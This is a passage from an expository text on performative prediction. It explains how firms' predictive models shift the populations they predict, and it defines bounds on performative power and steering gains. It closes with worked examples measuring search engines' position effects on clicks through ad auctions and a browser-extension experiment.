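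Bracale and colleagues instead infer costs from data collected before and after a deployment. They assume that the analyst knows what people gain from a given score. Even then, no finite number of deployments can reveal a completely general cost function, because each deployment shows only one place to which people with given features moved. Bracale and colleagues therefore restrict the cost to a Bregman divergence,

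cost = φ(x′) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(x′ − x),

which is the gap at x′ between a convex curve φ and its tangent at x. The analyst then has to learn one curve instead of a separate cost for every pair of x and x′. The method searches for the curve that best reconciles the two sets of data, given what people stood to gain. It needs only the two distributions and doesn't have to follow individuals.

Bracale and colleagues tested this on real credit records with simulated responses, using 200 samples from before deployment and 200 from after. When they deliberately gave the method the wrong benefit function, its cost estimates were biased, but its predictions of people's responses stayed accurate because the two errors offset each other. A forecast of the steering gain can therefore still be accurate, since the gain depends only on the responses. The predictions got worse for candidate models that put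 much more weight on the feature than the deployed model had, because applicants then moved into regions with little data. The guaranteed accuracy also declines quickly with the number of features. Halving the error bound with d features takes 2ᵈ times as many people, or about 1,000 times as many for ten features.

Like any before-and-after comparison, the method also counts outside changes, such as the effects of a recession, as responses to the model. The assumption that people are perfectly rational is also doubtful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that standard strategic models predict abrupt jumps in behavior that often don't appear in practice. With a fixed cutoff, for instance, these models predict that everyone within reach of the cutoff moves exactly to it while everyone else stays put.

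### Assuming the response in advance

With a strong enough assumption, an analyst can estimate a new model's performative risk using only data from before any deployment. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, do this for models that label people "yes" or "no", with the share of wrong labels as the loss. They assume linear drift, meaning that a label changes a person's chance of the outcome according to

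new chance = a × old chance + b,

with one pair of constants for people labeled "yes" and another for people labeled "no".

One of their examples is a prognosis that acts like a placebo. A model tells some patients that their disease will get worse, and the stress raises their chance of getting worse by a fraction s of the gap between their original chance and 100%. Good news has no effect. Suppose the model gives bad news to 40% of patients, of whom 70% would have got worse anyway, and good news to the other 60%, of whom 20% will get worse. On the original data, the model is wrong for 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 24% of patients. If s is 0.1, the 70% rises to 73% and the error falls to 22.8%, a steering gain of 0.012.

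Kirev and colleagues prove that their version of this calculation is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average over repeated samples from the original population. But the original data contain no information about s. If the analyst knows only that s lies between 0 and 0.2, the steering gain lies between 0 and 0.024, and more of the same data won't narrow that range. Kirev and colleagues also prove that if the analyst knows each constant only to within an interval, then for any learning method there are cases in which, at least half the time, it chooses a model whose loss exceeds the lowest possible by at least a quarter of the intervals' total width.

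Knowing the response can lead to an unwelcome recommendation. If s is close to 1, the most accurate policy is to tell all patients that they will get worse, because nearly all of them will then get worse. In simulations with strong effects, Kirev and colleagues' method reached accuracies of up to 100% by choosing labels that came true because they were predicted.

### A wrong response model or too few data

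Lin and Zrnic worked out how much an imperfect response model can cost. An analyst fits a response model to data from several deployments and then chooses the predictor with the lowest simulated loss. The excess risk is the amount by which this predictor's actual loss exceeds the lowest possible, and

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + sampling error).

The misspecification error is the largest error, over all candidate predictors, that would remain in the response model's estimate of performative risk even with unlimited data, so collecting more data doesn't reduce it. The sampling error is the largest additional error, over the same predictors, due to limited data. For many common response models, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of observations.

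In Lin and Zrnic's example of a biased coin, the forecast θ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the true chance of a "yes" is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², but the analyst leaves out the squared term and fits 0.5 + βθ to the results of forecasts chosen at random. By Lin and Zrnic's formula, β settles at 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25. For a forecast of 1, the fitted line gives a 75% chance of a "yes", while the true chance is 80%. Changing the forecast from 0 to 1 lowers the true chance of a "no" from 0.5 to 0.2, so the true steering gain is 0.30, compared with 0.25 from the fitted line.

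Adding the squared term to the response model removes this error, but the analyst then has to estimate two numbers from the same data. The typical error in the predicted steering gain is about:

| Observations | Straight line | Curve with a squared term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With 100 observations, the line does better than the curve, even though the curve is the right model. The curve overtakes the line at about 360 observations, and beyond that the line hardly improves. Even so, the line recommends a forecast of 0.75, whose loss of 0.219 is close to the 0.200 of the best forecast, 1. The shortfall of 0.019 is well within Lin and Zrnic's bound of 0.10. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) similarly bounds how far the recommended model itself can be from the true optimum, provided that the risk has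 enough curvature.

When baseline data are plentiful, misspecifying the response model affects the steering gain but not the learning gain, which compares two models on data that already exist. In the coin example, the analyst can score a forecast of 1 on the baseline data and find its loss of 0.5. Only Risk(θ, D(θ)) comes from the simulation, and any error in it passes in full to the steering gain and the total. The learning gain is also open to error if the baseline is itself simulated, for example if a company has never withheld its forecasts and uses the response model to guess what people would do without them.

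Lin and Zrnic also consider a response model that describes most people correctly while the rest behave arbitrarily. If 5% of people behave arbitrarily and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the predicted steering gain can be wrong by at most 0.05, apart from sampling error. An error of that size would be tolerable if the predicted gain were 0.30, but if it were 0.01, the true gain could be negative.

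### Bounding the gain without a response model

An analyst who trusts none of these models can still put limits on the steering gain. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, show that a new model's performative risk must lie within

Risk(θ, D(φ)) ± L × ε × distance between θ and φ.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move for each unit of distance between two models, and L is the most that the loss can change for each unit of movement in the data. The analyst measures the first term by scoring the new model on current data, so the margin covers only the effect of steering. With several past deployments, the analyst can calculate a range from each and keep their overlap.

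For the fitness app, this example uses absolute error as the loss, so L is 1, and ignores variation between users. It assumes that an extra workout in the forecast never moves the mean by more than 0.5. On the data from deploying 10, the forecast of 14 has a loss of 2 and the margin is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so its performative risk is between 0 and 4. On the data from deploying 12, the loss and margin are both 1, which narrows the range to between 0 and 2. The steering gain over forecasting 10 must then be between 0 and 2. It is 2 for the linear response and 1 for the response that levels off.

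This method still needs a value for ε. The two deployments show an average response of 0.5 between 10 and 12, but they don't rule out a steeper response in places. If ε could be 1, the steering gain could be anywhere from −1 to 2, so the analyst couldn't tell whether steering would help or hurt.

The bound is too wide to use when its margin is larger than the difference the firm needs to detect. Suppose that each percentage-point change in the video service's forecast moves a viewer's chance of watching by at most one point. For the small update to forecasts of 53% and 47%, the margin on the Brier score is 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018. The learning gain is 0.0051, so the service can be sure before launch that the update will lower its loss. For the full move to 80% and 20%, the margin is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the learning gain is −0.03, so the total gain could be anything from −0.21 to 0.15.

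Squared error on numerical outcomes widens the margin further because L depends on the largest possible error. If users might do up to 30 workouts, L for a forecast of 14 is 2 × 16 = 32. The margin from the deployment of 10 becomes 64, compared with a steering gain of 3 or 4. Neural networks add another difficulty because two networks with very different parameters can make nearly the same predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version of sensitivity that uses the distance between predictions instead of the distance between parameters.

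More deployments narrow the range, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If ten deployments cover the possible values of one parameter, covering five parameters equally finely takes 100,000. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore use the bound mainly to rule models out. If a candidate's lowest possible risk is above another model's highest possible risk, the firm can discard the candidate without deploying it.

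### Measuring the response in small steps

A firm that can deploy slight variations of its current model can measure how the population responds to them and change the model gradually. In *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, Du, Xie and Dong (2026) score each candidate model on current data and add an estimate of the population's response based on these small variations. They deploy the most promising candidate and compare the actual fall in loss with the predicted one. If the prediction was poor, they reject the candidate and allow only a smaller change to the model next time.

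The fitness app shows why the steps have to be small. At a forecast of 12, users average 13, so the squared loss is 1. Small variations would show that raising the forecast also raises the mean, which increases the loss for a forecast of 12. The method would therefore predict a loss of 0.75 for a forecast of 12.5 and 3 for a forecast of 14, while the linear response gives 0.56 and 0. The estimate is wrong because it leaves out an interaction: raising the mean increases the loss for a forecast of 12 but reduces it for a forecast of 14.

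Du and colleagues compared their method with several others on credit and income data with simulated responses. When everyone responded in the same linear way, methods that fitted a response model of the right form did better with the same number of samples. When two groups responded in opposite directions, Du and colleagues' method did best. In that test, Miller and colleagues' two-stage method finished further from its goal than it had started, because a single fitted shift can't describe both groups.

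This method requires many deployments. Each round needs one for the current model, one for each parameter and one for the candidate, so a model with ten parameters needs twelve per round. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these trials may affect the people exposed to them even when the firm rejects the candidate.

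## Performative power: how far a firm can move a population

The bounds at the end of the previous section depend on how sensitive people are to changes in a model, which an analyst usually has to assume. Performative power is a related quantity that experiments can partly measure. It is the largest average change in participants' data that a firm can cause by choosing among a stated set of actions. Hardt and colleagues introduced it partly for competition authorities, who struggle to measure the power of platforms that charge users nothing. The underlying idea goes back to at least 1928, when, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, Morgenstern recognized that a monopoly forecast influences events differently from several competing ones.

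### The definition and its five choices

In symbols, performative power is

P = largest value, over actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is person u's current data, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. E denotes the expected value.

In the two-group example, suppose the data are each viewer's chance of watching the clip, and the only action is launching the new model. Group A goes from 60% to 80% and group B from 40% to 20%, so each viewer's chance changes by 0.2 and P is 0.2. The overall viewing rate stays at 50%, but the opposite changes don't cancel in P because the formula averages the size of each person's change, regardless of direction.

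An investigator has to settle five things before calculating P, starting with who the participants are. On a video platform, they could be viewers, whose data would be the hours they spend on some type of content, or video makers, whose data would be the length and description of their videos. The size of the group also affects P. If the viewers in the example are a quarter of all subscribers, P for all subscribers is at least 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

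Suppose the investigator records whether each viewer watched, as 1 or 0, instead of the viewer's chance of watching. A rise from 60% to 80% in group A could then mean that 20% of viewers started watching and nobody stopped, for an average change of 0.2. It could also mean that 40% started and 20% stopped, for an average change of 0.6. No experiment can distinguish these cases, because nobody experiences both deployments at once. The data therefore show only that the average change is at least 0.2.

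The distance should reflect what the investigator cares about. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the burden of making changes if the concern is video makers, and something closer to harm if the concern is viewers. The units also matter, since P is 60 times as large in seconds as in minutes.

The last two choices, the set of actions and the reference state, can change P even when the firm and its audience stay the same. The section on logs assumed that each extra point on a forecast raises the chance of watching by two thirds of a point. Under that assumption, a service that may choose any forecasts from 0% to 100% can move viewers by up to 33 points from their behavior under the old model's 50% forecasts, so P is 0.33. Once the new model is live and viewing stands at 80% and 20%, P rises to 0.53, because the service could now reverse its forecasts and move everyone 53 points in the opposite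 direction.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes performative power as a family of definitions and includes the reference action in the formula. According to the paper, an investigator can use performative power to ask what a firm could do or to measure what it did.

### Why one action gives a lower bound

P is a maximum, so it can't be smaller than the effect of any single allowed action. An investigator who measures an average change of 0.2 from one action knows that P is at least 0.2, without knowing what the firm wants, who its rivals are or what else it could have done. Studies of how an item's position on a page affects clicks can provide such lower bounds.

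The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because finding that one action has no effect doesn't show that the others have none. It also requires knowing the effect of applying the action to everybody. An experiment that changes recommendations for a few people measures that effect only if people don't influence one another.

Trying many actions and reporting only the largest estimate biases the result upward. If 20 actions all have no effect and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.01, the largest estimate will be about 0.02 on average. The investigator should therefore measure the action with the largest estimate again on new data.

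### From a shift in the data to a limit on steering

As before, L is the most that the loss can change for each unit of movement in the data. If a person's data move by some distance, the loss on that person changes by at most L times that distance. Averaging over people gives

size of the steering gain ≤ L × average shift ≤ L × P.

The second step requires that the baseline is the reference state, that the new model is among the allowed actions, and that the data include everything that affects the loss. If people's features changed as well as their viewing, a value of P for viewing alone would not limit the steering gain. The choice of units does not matter, because measuring distance in smaller units raises P and lowers L in proportion.

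Under the conversion rule, the expected squared loss changes by |1 − 2 × forecast| for each unit of change in the outcome probability, which is 0.6 for forecasts of both 80% and 20%. The outcome probability shifts by 0.2, so the limit on the steering gain is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The actual gain equals this limit because every viewer moved the same distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loss was equally sensitive to that movement at every forecast.

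The same reasoning limits how much a firm gives up by ignoring steering altogether. Supervised learning, the standard method in machine learning, fits a model to existing data. Let φ be the current deployment, s the model that fits its data best, and o the performative optimum. Then:

1. Deploying s changes its loss by at most LP, so Risk(s, D(s)) ≤ Risk(s, D(φ)) + LP.
2. No model fits the current data better than s, so Risk(s, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(o, D(φ)).
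3. Deploying o also changes its loss by at most LP, so Risk(o, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(o, D(o)) + LP.

Together these give

Risk(s, D(s)) ≤ Risk(o, D(o)) + 2LP.

Hardt and colleagues prove the result with 4LP because they let the training data come from any past deployment. The data from any deployment is at most P away from the current state, so the data from an old deployment and a new one can be up to 2P apart, and each LP in the argument becomes 2LP. Their proof uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over all ways of matching the people in one dataset to those in another. Matching each person with themselves is one of those ways, so the Wasserstein distance never exceeds the average shift used here.

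The 2LP result implies that the supervised model is close to optimal when P is close to zero, so showing this doesn't require the model-by-model comparison that Kehrenberg and colleagues described. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm with P near zero to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price, who can only respond to it.

Using the result this way requires an upper limit on P, but experiments on individual actions give lower limits. Suppose a firm's loss falls by 0.09 and L is 0.6. If P is at most 0.01, steering accounts for at most 0.006 of the 0.09, and learning accounts for at least 0.084. If an experiment shows only that P is at least 0.01, we can't tell how much of the fall came from steering and how much from learning. Finding an upper limit requires either testing every allowed action or relying on a theory of how people respond.

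### How loose the limit can be

In the two-group example, the limit is much too loose when the service may choose any forecasts. P is 0.33, and L is 1 because a forecast of 0% or 100% has the highest possible sensitivity, so 2LP is 0.67.

The supervised model would forecast 60% and 40%, the shares in the old data. Viewing would move to 67% and 33%, for a loss of 0.227. The performative optimum would forecast 100% and 0%, which would move viewing to 93% and 7%, for a loss of 0.067. The actual gap is 0.16, less than a quarter of the limit. The limit is useless here because a model with a loss of 0.227 can't be more than 0.227 worse than any other.

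| Contribution to the gap | Most the proof allows | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the supervised model's loss when the service deploys it | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| Supervised model's loss minus the optimum's, on the old data | 0 | −0.16 |
| Optimum's steering gain | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The proof allows for the possibility that deployment hurts the supervised model, but here deployment helps it slightly. The proof also leaves out the drawback of steering, which is that the optimum's extreme forecasts fit the old data badly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner concede that the limit isn't tight for every loss. They see its value in the contrast between a firm with no power, which can only fit current conditions, and one that can gain by changing them.

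The limit is more informative when people barely respond. If each extra point on a forecast moved viewing by only a hundredth of a point, P would be 0.005, and the supervised model would be within 0.01 of the optimum. The two models could still have quite different parameters. If the loss curves upward with strength γ, the distance between their parameters is at most √(8LP/γ), which shrinks more slowly than P because of the square root. With LP at 0.005 and γ at 2, the parameters could be up to 0.14 apart.

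### What limits a single firm

Hardt and colleagues tested the definition on strategic classification, the model described earlier in which people change their features if the benefit of a good score exceeds the effort or expense of changing them. They assume that everyone knows the rule and acts rationally, and that changing features leaves a person's true outcome the same.

Suppose being recommended is worth $50 to a video maker, who could earn $30 elsewhere, and each minute added to or cut from a video costs $5. The surplus over the outside option is $20, so the video maker will change a video by at most 4 minutes from its natural length. In general,

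P ≤ 2 × k × surplus,

where k is the largest distance that a unit of cost can buy. Here k is 0.2 minutes per dollar, so P is at most 8 minutes. The 2 is there because someone may already have moved 4 minutes in one direction and could move 4 minutes in the other. If other platforms paid $50, the surplus and P would both be zero. Even a monopoly can't move people, in this model, unless it offers them something better than the alternative.

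A rule that treats everyone alike falls well short of the limit. Suppose natural lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes, and the service recommends videos of at least 10 minutes. Makers whose videos would naturally run between 6 and 10 minutes stretch them to 10. The service can cause the largest change by moving the minimum to 14 (or to 6, with the same result). Makers who had stretched their videos to 10 minutes then return to their natural lengths, and makers whose videos run between 10 and 14 minutes stretch them to 14. These makers are 40% of the total and change their videos by an average of 2 minutes, so P is 0.8.

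If the service can set a separate required length for each maker, it can move those at their natural length by 4 minutes. It can move those who had stretched to 10 by between 4 and 8 minutes, an average of 6, so P is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm able to personalize fully can move every participant as far as that person is willing to go, which gives the highest P possible in the model.

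The surplus result is less reassuring for viewers than for video makers because it depends on change taking effort, and clicking on whatever is at the top of the page takes a viewer almost none. If people can change their data effortlessly, k has no upper limit and neither does the bound. Hardt and colleagues stress that framing, habit and addiction also give platforms influence that models of rational choice leave out.

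### Several firms sharing a population

Hardt and colleagues also consider an idealized economy in which C identical firms each serve an equal, randomly chosen share of the population. If one firm changes its model, only 1/C of the people respond, so its power is at most 1/C of a monopolist's. The firms reach a Nash equilibrium when none can lower its loss by changing its model alone. At equilibrium, each firm's model is within LP/C of the best fit to the data, where P is the monopolist's power. As C grows, the equilibrium approaches a performatively stable model. If the firms collude, they together have the monopolist's power and choose the performative optimum.

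The coin example from the first section shows the size of the effect. With C firms, working through the same calculation gives an equilibrium at θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/C). With μ and ε both at 0.2:

| Number of services | Forecast for keen viewers | Share who then watch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |
| 2 | 78.6% | 75.7% | 0.1847 |
| 10 | 75.6% | 75.1% | 0.1869 |
| Very many | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |

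Competition makes the forecasts more honest and the measured loss slightly worse.

This depends on every firm being judged on the whole population, including its rivals' customers. A real service usually scores its model on its own users, who respond fully to its forecasts. If users don't switch between services, each service faces the monopolist's problem and would forecast 83.3% however many rivals it has. Its power over the whole population is small, but its reported accuracy depends on its power over its own users, which is undiminished.

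Hardt and Mendler-Dünner leave open how performative power behaves when firms enter a market, merge or have the same investors. In the equal-shares model, a merger of two firms would raise the limit on power from 1/C of a monopolist's for each firm to 2/C for the merged firm.

### When two firms have no power at all

In another model, customers do switch. Two lenders each set a minimum credit score. A lender gains a fixed amount from a borrower who repays and loses the same amount on one who defaults. Applicants go to whichever lender has the lower minimum, choosing at random if the two are equal, and will make some effort to raise their scores enough to qualify.

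As long as lending is profitable, each lender can take all the business by setting its minimum score slightly below the other's. The undercutting stops when half of the accepted applicants default and profits are zero. A lender that then raises its minimum loses all its applicants to the other, and nobody's score changes. Lowering the minimum does change scores, but the lender loses money. Hardt and colleagues count only actions that don't lose money, so each lender's P is zero. The result resembles Bertrand competition, where two sellers of identical goods are enough to drive the price down to cost.

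Performative power is zero partly because of that restriction on actions. A lender with patient investors could run at a loss for a while and change how people behave. The model also assumes that the services are perfect substitutes and that people lose nothing by switching, but a viewer who leaves a video service may lose years of viewing history.

Even though each firm has zero performative power, the market still affects what people do. Applicants just below the minimum still spend money to reach it. Neither lender can change that by raising its minimum alone, but both could by raising theirs together.

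*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) studies firms that compete for users by offering accurate classifiers. It finds that the competition stabilizes quickly and usually serves users well, though a firm that maximizes accuracy without considering its rivals can harm itself and users. This fits the view that competition restrains firms that make predictions, but users in this market benefit from accuracy, whereas a lender's accuracy can harm applicants.

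### Market share and the Lerner index

Economists have older measures of a firm's power. The Lerner index is

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price,

where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. In a perfectly competitive market the price equals marginal cost and the index is zero. A video service that charges viewers nothing has no index on the viewers' side, since the formula would divide by zero. Hardt and colleagues add that nobody knows what a competitive digital market would look like, so there is no clear standard to compare profits with.

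Market share is easier to measure than performative power. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which US regulators use, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so two equal firms score 5,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Hardt and colleagues object that an account on a platform is often free and easy to open, so a large share may not give the platform much power over its users. Counting accounts also gives someone who never logs in the same weight as someone who watches for hours a day.

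The two lenders score 5,000 with half the market each, yet neither has any performative power. A service with 10% of viewers could have as much power as one with half the market. If the smaller service moved each of its viewers by 50 points and the larger moved each of its viewers by 10, each would have a power of 0.05 over all viewers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a firm needs both reach and influence over the people it reaches to have performative power.

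If a regulator overlooks a competitor, its calculation of market shares will be wrong, but an experiment measuring performative power would still reflect people's ability to go elsewhere. The regulator still has to choose which population to measure, which is much the same problem as defining a market. In the last example, switching from the service's own users to everyone who watches video online changes the answer from 0.5 to 0.05.

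### What a high or low value leaves open

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes firms with high performative power as able to steer people toward outcomes more profitable for the firm. The definition supports a weaker claim, because it measures how far people move but not in which direction. Suppose viewers had reacted against the new model's promotions, so that 40% of group A and 60% of group B watched. Everyone would still have moved by 0.2, but the loss would have risen from 0.28 to 0.40. Similarly, a school that helps students with low forecasts succeed has high power but a negative steering gain. High power makes a large steering gain possible, but checking whether one occurred requires measuring the loss on both sets of data.

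A low value of P can mislead if the set of actions is too narrow. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues argue that institutions also exercise power by disclosing, approximating or obscuring their models, though they don't calculate P. The 2LP limit extends to their case, in which a firm publishes one model and uses another, because the proof still works if the firm scores itself with one model on data that another produced. But the set of actions must then cover everything the firm might publish, including vague or false descriptions of its model. An investigator who lists only the candidate models will understate P.

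A platform may also steer people without changing any prediction about them. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that chooses which users can observe which others. Users want to follow their own preferences and to act in step with everyone else, but they can't see the whole network. Showing people more about users who are strongly inclined to act raises total activity, and showing more about reluctant users lowers it. Two extreme networks give the lowest and highest totals the platform can reach. Unlike P, this range distinguishes increases from decreases, and it accounts for users' influence on one another. However, it covers only total activity and holds only if the model of users' behavior is right.

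### Power and harm

Performative power does not imply harm, whereas in a textbook market a firm with the power to raise its price makes all its customers worse off. The same change of 0.05 could be a rise in graduation rates or a rise in gambling. Performative power is also an average, so a P of 0.01 could mean that everyone's behavior shifted slightly or that 1% of people changed completely.

Hardt and colleagues accept that power and harm are different. They propose the measure to flag markets that deserve a closer look, because power creates the potential for harm. To say more about harm, an investigator has to choose data that matter to people, a distance that tracks their interests, and actions that the firm really takes, and even then any conclusion about harm needs a separate argument.

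Suppose applicants with a true credit score of 600 repay half the time, and a loan is worth enough that people will work to raise their score by up to 40 points. A lender that fits its rule to unmanipulated data sets the minimum at 600, and applicants with true scores from 560 to 600 game their scores to qualify. The minimum with the fewest errors after deployment is 640, because the applicants who can reach it are exactly those with true scores of at least 600. But people between 600 and 640, who used to qualify without effort, now have to raise their scores to get a loan. For someone at 600, the effort cancels out the entire benefit of the loan. The more an applicant stands to gain from a loan, the higher the lender can set this hurdle.

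Participants can sometimes turn a platform's influence to their own advantage. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider a group of video makers who add the same hidden mark to their videos and get the platform's model to associate it with success. If the group makes up a share α of the training data and a share ξ of other videos carry the mark by chance, the model promotes a marked video with probability at least

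1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

With α at 1% and ξ at 0.01%, this is 99%. If promotion adds $10 to a video's revenue, each member gains about $9.90, and the gain grows with the effect of the platform's predictions. The calculation assumes that the mark doesn't put viewers off and the platform doesn't filter it out.

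## Measuring a search engine's power over clicks

Swapping two items on a page is a convenient way to put a lower bound on the performative power of a search engine or recommender system. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to calculate that bound from the measured effect of a swap.

### From a swap to a lower bound

Suppose a platform scores many items for each viewer and displays the two with the highest scores, best first. A viewer's data are the chances of choosing each item or neither, say 40% for the first, 20% for the second and 40% for neither. If the platform swaps the items, the chances become 25% for the item that was first, 33% for the other and 42% for neither. The position effect is the 15-point fall for the item that was first.

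The bound takes three steps:

1. The swap is one of the platform's allowed actions, so performative power is at least the average change that the swap causes.
2. Each viewer's total change is at least the change for the item that used to be first.
3. The average size of those changes is at least as large as the average change, in which rises and falls can cancel.

Performative power P is therefore at least the position effect. Hardt and colleagues use a distance that adds up the changes over all the options. With that distance, the bound could be twice as high, because the chances sum to 100% and the other options gain whatever the first item loses. In the example, the changes are 15, 13 and 2 points, which add up to 30.

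The bound concerns a swap for everybody, but a typical study swaps the items for only some viewers. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume no interference, meaning that each viewer's choice depends only on what that viewer sees. If people also choose videos that their friends mention, a swap for everybody could have a larger effect than a swap for a few, and the bound would still hold. But if a demoted website responded to a swap for everybody by improving its page title, it might regain some clicks. The study would then overstate the effect of a swap for everybody, and the bound could be too high.

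### Advertisements that barely won their position

Comparing clicks on the first and second search ads doesn't isolate the effect of position, because Google doesn't assign positions at random. It ranks advertisers by AdRank, which is the advertiser's bid multiplied by a Quality Score. The Quality Score depends mainly on how often Google expects people to click. A famous shop may get more clicks than an unknown one in any position, and it will often be placed higher too.

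Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, dealt with this by comparing advertisements that barely won the higher position with advertisements that barely missed it. This is a regression discontinuity design in which the score is the gap between two neighboring advertisers' AdRanks and the cutoff is zero. An earlier patent application, Kalyanam and Narayanan's *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising* (2013), explains why advertisers could not choose their side of the cutoff. They never saw their rivals' AdRanks, and they learned their own Quality Scores only at the end of the day. They also had little reason to aim just above a rival, because the winner's price per click was only just enough to win:

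price per click ≈ next advertiser's bid × next advertiser's Quality Score ÷ winner's Quality Score.

If the next advertiser bids $1 with a Quality Score of 6, a winner with a Quality Score of 8 pays about $0.75, whether it bid $1 or $2.

Normally only Google can see both AdRanks. According to Zimmerman's *Sridhar Narayanan* (2015), the researchers had data from four retailers that had once been competitors. The largest had bought the other three, but all four kept advertising separately for a while. The patent application describes 23.7 million daily records over nine months. Only 330,336 of them (1.4%) had two of the retailers in neighboring positions and met the other requirements.

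In the 2015 study, moving an advertisement from second place to first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, meaning each time the advertisement appeared. The average in second place was 0.0233, so this was an increase of about 21%. Hardt and colleagues treat each search as a separate viewer and conclude that Google's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.0048. They call this a substantial ability to shape what people click on. The effect is large relative to the few clicks that advertisements get, but it amounts to only about one more click per 200 impressions for the advertisement that moved up.

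The bound also applies an estimate from near-ties between advertisers to every search. A well-known shop that outranks an unknown one by a wide margin might lose few clicks by moving down, because people would look for its name. Narayanan and Kalyanam found weaker effects for larger advertisers, for people who already knew the advertiser and for searches that named a brand or product. The bound is safer if the population includes only searches in which two advertisers nearly tied.

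The gain in clicks from moving up one place also varies by position. Zimmerman reports that moving an advertisement from third place to second brought no extra clicks, while moving it from fourth to third brought 10.7% more. The third advertisement in the right-hand column was next to the first unpaid result, where Narayanan thinks people tend to look.

The two accounts of this research disagree about whether a simple comparison of positions overstates or understates the effect of position. The 2015 paper found that it greatly exaggerated the effect, and Narayanan told Zimmerman that the true effect was sometimes only a third or a quarter as large. The patent application, whose description of the four retailers matches, reported that simple comparisons understated the effect. It suggests that this could happen when a shop that is already attracting customers through a catalog sale cuts its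 search bids, and so gets many clicks in a low position. Both accounts reported a gain at the top and little difference between second and third place. But an analyst with only a simple comparison could not have known whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

Power over clicks also differs from power over sales. In *Location, Location, Location*, Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith ran a field experiment with an online retailer's advertisements. Lower positions got fewer clicks, but a larger share of those clicks led to a purchase. For example, if first place gets 100 clicks and 2% lead to a purchase, while second place gets 80 clicks and 2.5% do, each position produces two sales. However, Narayanan and Kalyanam argue that randomizing one advertiser's bids, as experiments of this kind do, leaves a bias from the bids its rivals choose.

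### An experiment inside the browser

An outsider can avoid the auction by rearranging the page after it reaches the user's computer. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues built Powermeter, a Chrome extension that does this with Google and Bing. When a participant searches, the extension hides the page, applies a randomly chosen arrangement and then reveals the page. This takes about 40 milliseconds, which is too short for people to notice.

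On Google, the researchers compared six altered arrangements of the results page with the original, which some searches kept as a control. Three swapped two ordinary results, either the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. A fourth hid the shopping boxes, which are panels of products from Google's own shopping service, and a fifth hid both the boxes and the advertisements at the top. The sixth hid the boxes and advertisements and also swapped the first two results. On Bing, where the researchers expected few searches, they tested only the swap of the first two results.

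The extension picks an arrangement for each search, so the same person sees different arrangements during a day. The no-interference assumption therefore has to hold between searches, meaning that the arrangement on one search must not affect clicks in another. It could fail because a participant who noticed poor results in the morning might trust the first result less in the afternoon, even on an unaltered page.

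Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore kept the changes small, and participants in a first round of testing gave no sign of noticing them. The European Commission's investigation of Google had relied partly on a Bing experiment that ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Powermeter also kept the same arrangement when a participant reloaded a page or repeated a search, because assigning a new one could have revealed the change. The researchers discarded each participant's first four days of clicks, when people might behave differently because they had just joined a study. They also dropped clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. To protect privacy, the extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites.

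From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after these exclusions. Google accounted for 98.9% of them. The table shows how moving a result down the page affected its clicks.

| Search engine and swap | Result that moved down | Change in its click rate (points) | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first and second | First | −19 | 44% |
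| Google, first and third | First | −27 | 63% |
| Google, second and third | Second | −6 | 39% |
| Bing, first and second | First | −26 | 53% |

In the first row, the click rate fell from 43% to 24%. The paper's introduction gives the relative loss as 42%, but its results section gives 44%, which matches these rates. The Bing estimate is based on only about 600 searches, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn against relying on it.

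The outcome here is whether a person clicks on the result that Google placed first. Moving that result down two places shows that Google's performative power over these participants' searches is at least 0.27. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.0048 for advertisements, because the two have different denominators. The advertising study counted every impression, whereas Powermeter sent a record only when somebody clicked, so its click rates appear to be shares of clicks rather than of searches. If 40% of searches ended without a click under either arrangement, a fall of 19 points among clicks would be a fall of about 11 points among all searches. The records would also miss anyone who gave up without clicking because the best result had moved.

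The effect was larger for searches with more candidate results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results in these searches are closer in quality, so position matters more, but they don't present this as a causal finding.

### The Google Shopping case

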